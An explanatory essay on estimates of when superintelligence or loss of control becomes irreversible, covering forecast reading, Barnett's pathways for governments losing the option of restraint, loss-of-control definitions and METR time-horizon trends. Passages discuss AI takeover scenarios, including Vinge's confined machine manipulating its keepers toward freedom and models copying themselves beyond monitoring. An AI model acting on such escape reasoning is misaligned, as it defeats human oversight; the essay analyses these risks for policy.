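# How long until superintelligence cannot be stopped? Estimates of a point of no return and their effect on advocacy and policy

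## Background: the claim that only a few years remain

In the autumn of 2026 several senior researchers warned governments and the public that little time remained to bring advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told members of the US Congress in September that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). In November he gave European Union leaders in Dublin a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. The same month Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the US government's AI standards centre, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years",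 as quoted in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He used "takeover" to mean AI overpowering governments and making the decisions that people used to make.

The opposite view also appeared in the news. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called today's systems "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to need years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board. These people disagree about timing, but they were also addressing different questions. Hinton was estimating how much time legislators have left, Christiano was estimating the risk of an event, and Mitchell was describing the present. Anyone comparing such statements has to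 know which event each speaker means and what kind of number they are giving.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters define it differently, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says what would count. In a 2023 Popular Science article, *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, the computer scientist Sameer Singh complained that the lack of a consistent definition makes AGI hard to examine empirically.

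Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions of this term also vary. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote of systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole", which is a higher standard than outperforming the best individual in each field.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Running a finished model takes much less compute. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) puts the ratio of training compute to running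 compute at between 100 and 1,000 to one. The ratio is approximate because the compute needed to run a model depends on how much work it does. She concludes that a company that has trained one model able to do research could run a great many copies of it at once.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A company might fail at this and still control the system, for instance by restricting what it can access and switching it off when it misbehaves. Loss of control means that these measures have also failed, so that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly.

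Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human help. Forecasters often choose an earlier milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one called the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would fire its human software engineers rather than give up AI for coding. People could still be deciding which experiments are worth running at that point, so a date for the Automated Coder is earlier than a date for superintelligence.

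### How to read a forecast

A forecast of an uncertain date assigns probabilities to many years, but a headline has room for only one number. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might write down in December 2026 when she expects superintelligence to arrive.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 11% | 21% |
| 2029 | 8% | 29% |
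| 2030 | 5% | 34% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 50% |
| 2036–2050 | 25% | 75% |
| 2051–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

She gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027. Her most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but her median is 2035, meaning she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The mode comes before the median because her probabilities are concentrated in the next few years and then trail off over decades. She could consistently sign a letter warning that superintelligence may be a year away and tell a reporter that she would bet nine to one against it arriving that soon.

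Journalists have confused these numbers. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI development within a few years. Several newspapers covered the group's later forecast updates, and its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what the group regards as substantial errors in the coverage. One article compared an old most likely year (the mode) with Kokotajlo's new median. The same comparison in the table above would show a seven-year delay even though nothing had changed. The group conceded that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. Other articles attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website displayed by default, which was based on his colleague Eli Lifland's assumptions.

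Some forecasters give the probability of an event by a certain date without giving a median date. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, CBS News reported. His estimate is for extinction, so readers cannot infer from it when he expects superintelligence. Someone could also give that estimate and still think survival is much more likely.

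Some forecasts are conditional, meaning that they apply only if a stated assumption holds. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told CBS News that the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%" if society allows "a completely unfettered race". An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance that society does not allow such a race.

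The difference can be large. Suppose the invented forecaster's table assumes no government intervention, and she sees a 30% chance of a halt that comes in time and lasts past 2050. Her unconditional chance of superintelligence by the end of 2035 is then 35% (0.7 × 50%). Her unconditional median is in the late 2040s, when the table reaches about 71% (0.7 × 71% is roughly 50%), even though her view of the technology is unchanged. Someone planning a pension needs this later date, but a campaigner for a halt has good reason to quote the earlier one, because it describes what the halt is meant to prevent.

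An observer also cannot infer a person's median from their actions. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post about forecasts with a wide spread of dates, argued that most people should still concentrate on the early years, because the early cases are riskier and are easier to plan for, since less will have changed by then. By that reasoning, our forecaster might spend all her working time preparing for 2028.

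### Good, Vinge and the idea of a threshold

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) reprints the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He reasoned that people could have a sufficiently good machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", a task now called the alignment problem.

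The most commonly cited version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition when they quote Good, although it is the part of the statement that addresses control. Good supported building the machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought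 it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a nearer date in a much darker tone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he told a NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended" (Vinge, 1993). He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had jibed that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his later limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

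Like the researchers of 2026, Vinge thought that what follows would be a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but he disagreed with them about what anyone could do about it. He argued that even if every government understood and feared the threat, the work would go on, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only lets another get there first. People could influence the starting conditions and little more. He gave a date for the threshold, but not as a deadline for action, because he thought prevention was never possible. Hinton, when he tells Congress that it has a year, is assuming that legislation passed within the year could work.

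### The chain of links

Muehlhauser and Salamon call the intelligence explosion "a chain of events" leading from human-level AI, fairly rapidly, to systems of far greater capability. The claim that only a few years remain needs a longer chain:

1. AI capability keeps rising at something like its recent pace.
2. AI systems become able to do AI research with little human help.
3. That research soon produces superintelligence.
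4. People lose control of it.
5. The time left before that happens is shorter than the time people need to respond.

People can dispute each link separately, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier links are true, gives the whole chain only about a 33% chance.

Mitchell and West do not accept the argument from the capability trend. Extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue and that the measured skills are the ones that matter. Vinge himself admitted that hardware progress might level off and leave the world with very powerful machines that never "wake up". Hinton told Congress that predictions for superintelligence had shrunk from thirty or fifty years to a few. This is a change in researchers' opinions, so its weight as evidence depends on their reasons for it.

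Part of the difficulty in discussing automated AI research is that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Hinton told reporters that AI "is designing better AI" already and called this recursive self-improvement. CBS News uses the same phrase for a future breakthrough, when AI improves without human intervention. There is a long period between the two in which AI does more and more of the work while people continue to direct it. Two observers can agree on every fact about that period and still disagree about whether it counts as recursive self-improvement.

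The argument depends on Good's claim that automated research would "unquestionably" lead to superintelligence. Many have since questioned this, as Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the idea, acknowledges. Surveys of AI researchers show no consensus. Popular Science reports that of 738 researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in 2022, 33% thought a scenario of this kind likely or quite likely and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in the group's 2023 survey, 53% put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 50% or more, defined as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years. Opinion probably changed very little between the two surveys. The 2022 figures leave out a fifth of respondents, and if they answered "about even", adding them to the 33% gives exactly 53%. Both surveys are now at least three years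 old.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI smarter than humans could threaten human survival even if it arrived gradually. Someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion may therefore still fear superintelligence, but loses one of the main reasons to expect it within a few years.

Whether people would lose control of a superintelligence is a separate question, and the arguments so far rely heavily on analogy. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could restrict such machines with rules or physical confinement and examine their output safely. Vinge replied by comparing the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" to give the masters that happened to lead to freedom. Others object that intelligence is not power, since the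 cleverest people in history have seldom been the most powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that the gap between a superintelligence and any human could be far larger than the gaps among humans, and that it could work as thousands or millions of copies. This weakens the comparison with clever individuals, but it does not settle how much those copies could do while people still owned the data centres.

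The time needed to respond depends on governments and companies as much as on AI. Whether there is still time to act depends on both the estimated date and the lead time of the remedy, from the decision to act until the remedy works. A government able to shut down every large data centre within a week would have time even on Hinton's estimate. If the only remedy is a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate and enforce, it may already be late on West's estimate.

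## What counts as a point of no return

In 2020, five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people should plan their careers around the date when they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which could come years before any AI is in power. Someone who expects a takeover in fifteen years might count on having five years to help after a decade of academic training, but by then it could be too late to reduce the risk much.

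In one of his examples, the makers of a superhuman AI still keep it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and the only defence would be another unaligned AI. The conquest might take years, but it is already too late to prevent it.

His other two examples involve no superhuman AI. In one, many weaker systems have spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve faster than the methods for aligning them, and they make so much money that every proposal to slow down fails politically. People wish they had built a movement earlier, when there was less opposition. In the other, AI is good at little except persuasion. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and debate has become so tribal that no government or AI project will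 take the risk seriously. If Kokotajlo is right about these cases, the point of no return could come before AGI.

Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made the same point about existential risks in general and used climate change as his example. The effects of emissions are delayed, so a society can pass the point of no return while the damage is still small. Ord advises focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. The parallel is limited because climate scientists can use physics to estimate the delay between emissions and warming, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how long political opposition to slowing AI will take to become too strong to overcome.

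### Whether there is such a day

LessWrong forum readers argued about the idea in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. One compared it to asking when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball. The answer depends on what will be used to stop it. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so a net that can hold it at up to 19.6 metres per second works for the first two seconds of the fall, and a net that can take twice that speed works for the first four.

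The same commenter doubted that there would be a single date even for AI as a whole, because people lose influence continuously. They lost some when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A pessimist with short timelines should therefore think most of the loss has already happened. Another commenter pointed out that influence can also grow, since people who understand a problem better can do more about it.

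Kokotajlo had conceded part of this in the last paragraph of the post, where he wrote that people might lose their influence over several years and that the loss might have begun long ago. In the comments he agreed that a point of no return is always relative to some group with influence to lose, and he offered to label the single date a toy model. But he kept his definition, which ignores earlier losses and places the point where most of the influence people have today is gone. His critic still objected that Kokotajlo had treated gradual loss as an afterthought, when in the critic's view the loss really is gradual and any date only approximates it.

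The critic seems right that the date of a point of no return depends on the remedy and on who would use it. But the example of the net shows that the date for a particular remedy can be quite definite. Anyone who says "we" have until 2028 needs to say who "we" are and what they would do. Kokotajlo's "we" was a small community working on AI risk, which could lose all its influence while governments still had the power to close every data centre.

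### How governments could lose the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether major governments could still restrict frontier AI development sufficiently if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks.

Barnett's remedy comes from an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the limit, they would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, install mechanisms that detect prohibited training, and track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites. They would also restrict research that would let people train capable models with less compute or on scattered machines, and verify one another's compliance. People could go on using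 existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A system that automates AI research would count even if it were otherwise harmless. His deadline therefore comes well before superintelligence.

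Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose this option, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Pathway | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult |
| Hardware | Someone subverts the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Training threshold | Distributed training, on many small clusters at once | Difficult |
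| Training threshold | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| Training threshold | New methods, including running models for longer | Almost impossible |
| Training threshold | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases one that runs without people | Almost impossible |
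| Politics | Society depends on AI and the public supports it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Politics | States lack the will to deter and punish violations | Reversible |
| Politics | Power shifts between states, or they go to war | Difficult |

The hardware pathways depend on the absolute number of chips that governments fail to find. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier. But a government that finds almost all the chips may still miss enough for one large training run. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and states might stockpile chips before a ban they see coming or refuse to open military sites to inspectors.

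Improving algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range wide enough to change any deadline substantially. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, it would take a little over eight years before someone could train an equally capable model on ten chips with the same training time. At the fast rate, it would take a little over two. Progress may not follow either rate for that long, but a regime that monitors only large clusters could become useless much sooner at the fast rate.

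In the political pathways, governments could act but do not. Companies lobby, investors have bet on continued progress, and the public may like its AI assistants. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitor each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

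Barnett rates five pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. All five in the worst category involve methods or software that people can copy at almost no cost. Three of the four reversible ones are failures of political will or trust, and governments can change their minds. Training a dangerous model is itself one of the fifteen pathways, and Barnett judges that eight of the others can lead directly to it. Subverted chip monitoring is one of the eight, so although a government could in principle repair that failure, the results may be permanent if the government discovers the problem too late.

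The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he gives no scoring method. They are also less settled than they appear in the table. For example, he rates the inability to track existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible".

### Why training is the place to intervene

Barnett's regime targets training because training is hard to hide. He estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors can look for a building that holds that many chips, but to control the use of a dangerous model they would have to find and monitor every small cluster that could run it. If the model could do AI research, those clusters could produce the next advance.

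Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies, because developers run the model on many machines at once and repeatedly save its state. Even with tamper-proof records of training, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off, which would be easier for the developer's own staff than for outsiders. A state could show inspectors an erased disk, but its rivals would still have to trust that it had no other copy or assume that it had kept one.

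A government that learns of such a model after training would need to monitor the developer's computers and watch for theft, although a copy might already be elsewhere. Once the weights are public, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running them. If the model can also acquire computers and copy itself without human help, the remaining remedies are extreme. He cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres have shielding.

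For this remedy, the last moment to act is before the first dangerous model exists. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce it, because developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Barnett adds that researchers cannot yet measure whether a finished system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself. It is also unknown how many untracked chips would be too many. He writes, "We may only know once we have passed a threshold", and concludes that governments should act early.

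His conclusion applies to governments that want a high level of assurance. He accepts that monitoring every large training run matters less to a government that tolerates more risk by relying on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports. Such a government keeps its options for longer by his account, but they are weaker.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than thirty countries and international bodies helped to guide, uses the same definition of loss of control as the background section. Regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and only the "impossible" case is a point of no return. A government that could regain control only by shutting down the internet for a month would have lost control under this definition, but it would not have passed a point of no return.

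Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, whereas a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore refers to "no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that ignores a request, so loss of control would have happened years ago.

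To reduce the confusion, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They also describe an earlier "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain by themselves, the capabilities, access and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger such as misalignment or a malfunction is missing. They think society will probably reach this state, but they do not regard it as a point of no return, because monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans might hold off the trigger indefinitely. Barnett is less hopeful about a world with dangerous models, and much of the disagreement is about whether people could monitor every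 copy.

When humans might lose control of AI depends on more than its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the AI must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The trends that forecasters extrapolate mainly concern the first condition. Companies and governments decide the third, so two people who agree about future capabilities can still disagree about when, or whether, loss of control will happen.

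### AI that no longer needs people

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, proposes a much later milestone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that run the mines, factories, power plants and robots they depend on, so that they could maintain and multiply themselves if a plague killed every human. AI that killed everyone before this point would soon lose its electricity and supply of chips. Cotra therefore thinks AI would probably need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction deliberately.

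Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance in the next twenty and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about the physical world. Manufacturers are already producing humanoid robots by the thousand, and Cotra suspects that these are of little use because their software is poor. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, since nobody can build a machine with the touch, endurance and low repair costs of a human worker. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a fully capable prototype to the hundreds of millions of robots an economy would need. He also points out that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in its workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on such work, and that more intelligent systems could learn it by trial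 and error. She also takes seriously a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent systems design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. If that route is possible, Lee's argument about factories and repairs is much weaker.

The deadline for preventing extinction could come before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. One of these is an AI-run economy that still depends on human labor, with workers wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He estimates that it would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, and he hopes nobody would put up with it. Tens of millions of workers could in principle stop an AI by going on strike, but they would have to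 know that nobody controlled the system they worked for, and enough of them would have to give up their wages.

### Gradual disempowerment

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to describe AI systems actively undermining human oversight. They distinguish this from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer control the outcome. Some researchers, including Kulveit and colleagues in a 2025 paper, call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. The process has no day of takeover, so a date for its point of no return has to come from a model of how human control declines.

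Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper, offers such a model. He supposes that institutions chase visible crises, that human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside an AI's recommendations, and that officials therefore delegate more decisions. With less practice they become less able to question the AI, which makes further delegation look sensible. Elections continue and people keep their formal authority, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. Sahoo expresses the loss of human capacity, C, from one year to the next as

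C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

where D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate, δ is the annual loss that delegation causes, and α is a further annual loss that applies only when people leave their capacity unused. Once C falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to pay, and Sahoo calls the loss irreversible.

He takes his rates from studies of other subjects, such as manufacturers that outsourced work, privatised British prisons and the Pentagon's use of contractors, and tries three sets of values. The table's two right-hand columns show the results of his equation, with two arbitrary thresholds, for a simple case in which institutions delegate everything from the start and leave their own capacity unused.

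| Annual losses (δ, α) | Sahoo's time until irreversibility | Time until 10% of capacity remains | Time until 5% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 2% | 40–50 years | 45 years | 58 years |
| 8%, 9% | 15–20 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 15%, 15% | 8–12 years | 6 years | 8 years |

The point of no return comes anywhere from 8 to 50 years after AGI, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured for AI in government. The choice of threshold also affects the date, by thirteen years at the slow rates. Because the paper describes government after AGI, a calendar date would also require a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

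Sahoo accepts that the timing varies greatly, but he takes confidence from all three versions reaching the same outcome. His equation guarantees this because it has no term by which capacity could grow. His historical evidence is also weak. It is a single case unrelated to AGI, a reported 39% fall in US federal spending on prevention between 2007 and 2024. He also describes the 2007 figure of $150 billion as about 86% of all federal spending, but total federal spending was in the trillions. The mechanism he describes may still be real, but his model gives no good reason to prefer one date to another.

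### From an outcome to a last date to act

Once someone has chosen an outcome and a remedy, the calculation is a subtraction:

last date to act = date of the outcome − lead time of the remedy

The EU's AI Act shows how long a lead time can be. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026, about five and a quarter years later. If a law that took as long were the only way to prevent something that would otherwise happen at the end of 2030, legislators would have needed to propose it by the autumn of 2025.

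Five and a quarter years may overestimate the lead time for a law aimed at a known danger, because the Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. But a rule doesn't necessarily work as soon as officials can enforce it. If the first investigations take two years, the lead time is more than seven.

The invented forecaster from the background section had a median of 2035 for superintelligence. Suppose she also expects AI that can automate AI research by the end of 2033 and self-sufficient AI by the end of 2040. The table gives her last date to act for three outcomes and three remedies. Two of the remedies, an emergency shutdown that takes a week and a treaty that takes fifteen years, are hypothetical.

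| Outcome to prevent | Expected date | Shutdown of data centres (one week) | Law at the AI Act's pace (5¼ years) | Treaty (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can automate AI research | End of 2033 | Late December 2033 | Autumn 2028 | End of 2018 |
| Superintelligence | End of 2035 | Late December 2035 | Autumn 2030 | End of 2020 |
| Self-sufficient AI | End of 2040 | Late December 2040 | Autumn 2035 | End of 2025 |

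Without changing her view of the technology, a person could put the point of no return as early as 2018 or as late as 2040, depending on how she defines it. She could tell one audience that it is already too late for a treaty and another that there are years left to pass a law.

A shutdown in late December 2040 is less believable than some of the other dates, because it would come five years after superintelligence and assumes that the AI would still let people close the data centres. The formula should therefore use the date by which the remedy must be in place to work, which may be long before the harm. For Barnett's regime, that date is when the first dangerous model is trained, even if that model or its successors do no damage until many years later.

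The dates in the table also rest on medians, so by her own estimate someone who acts on the date listed has an even chance of being too late. She gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Legislators working at the AI Act's pace would have had to begin in the autumn of 2022 to have a 90% chance of getting a law in place before superintelligence.

The lead time can also change. Parliaments sometimes pass emergency laws in days, and a serious accident might persuade governments to accept inspections they would refuse today. For a regime like Barnett's, however, delay probably lengthens the lead time, because inspectors will have more chips to find and will need to monitor smaller clusters as training becomes cheaper. The last date to act would then be earlier, even if forecasts of superintelligence stayed the same.

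## How a date is calculated from capability trends

To work out the last date to act, a forecaster first needs a date for the outcome. Many get one by extending a trend, most often one from METR, the research group where Cotra works. METR estimates the length of tasks an AI model can complete. The forecaster picks a task length that would matter and extends the trend to find when models would reach it.

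### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and it indicates the task's difficulty, not how long the model works. When a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

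METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It runs the AI model being tested six times on each task and records how often the model succeeds.

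Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^k)

The number k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% for a task as long as the horizon. With k = 1 and a horizon of 16 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task.

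The curve smooths over uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the figures in the following table come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

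| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last entry is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

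### From a horizon to a date

The doubling time depends on which models a forecaster includes. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, then in a little over three months between o1 and Mythos Preview. METR's original estimate, from models since 2019, was seven months. When METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more long tasks, it found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, and many forecasters now use about four months.

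Choosing which trend to extend means judging which past years the next few will resemble. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expects the recent pace of progress to slow from 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding, from a small base, their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They cannot keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

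METR extends the trend as an exponential because an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first, so the good fit is little help in predicting when a slowdown might come.

With a doubling time chosen, the rest is arithmetic:

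time needed = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes about 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
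|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 10 months (January 2027) | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| Working year | 20 months (late 2027) | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a shorter-term forecast made with this method. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her median to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

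### What METR reported in autumn 2026

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on a new set of tasks, some of them far longer and more open-ended than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Extrapolating at that rate from 40 hours in September 2026 gives a horizon of a working month in April 2027 and a working year in May 2028. These dates are close to the ones in the four-month column, although the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

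Another METR report, from 5 November, alarmed people more. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a speed-up of 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

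If progress doubled in speed and cut the doubling time from four months to two, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach a working year by about August 2027. Cotra described a more extreme possibility, saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). This outcome would depend on AI continuing to speed up its own development, which the next section examines.

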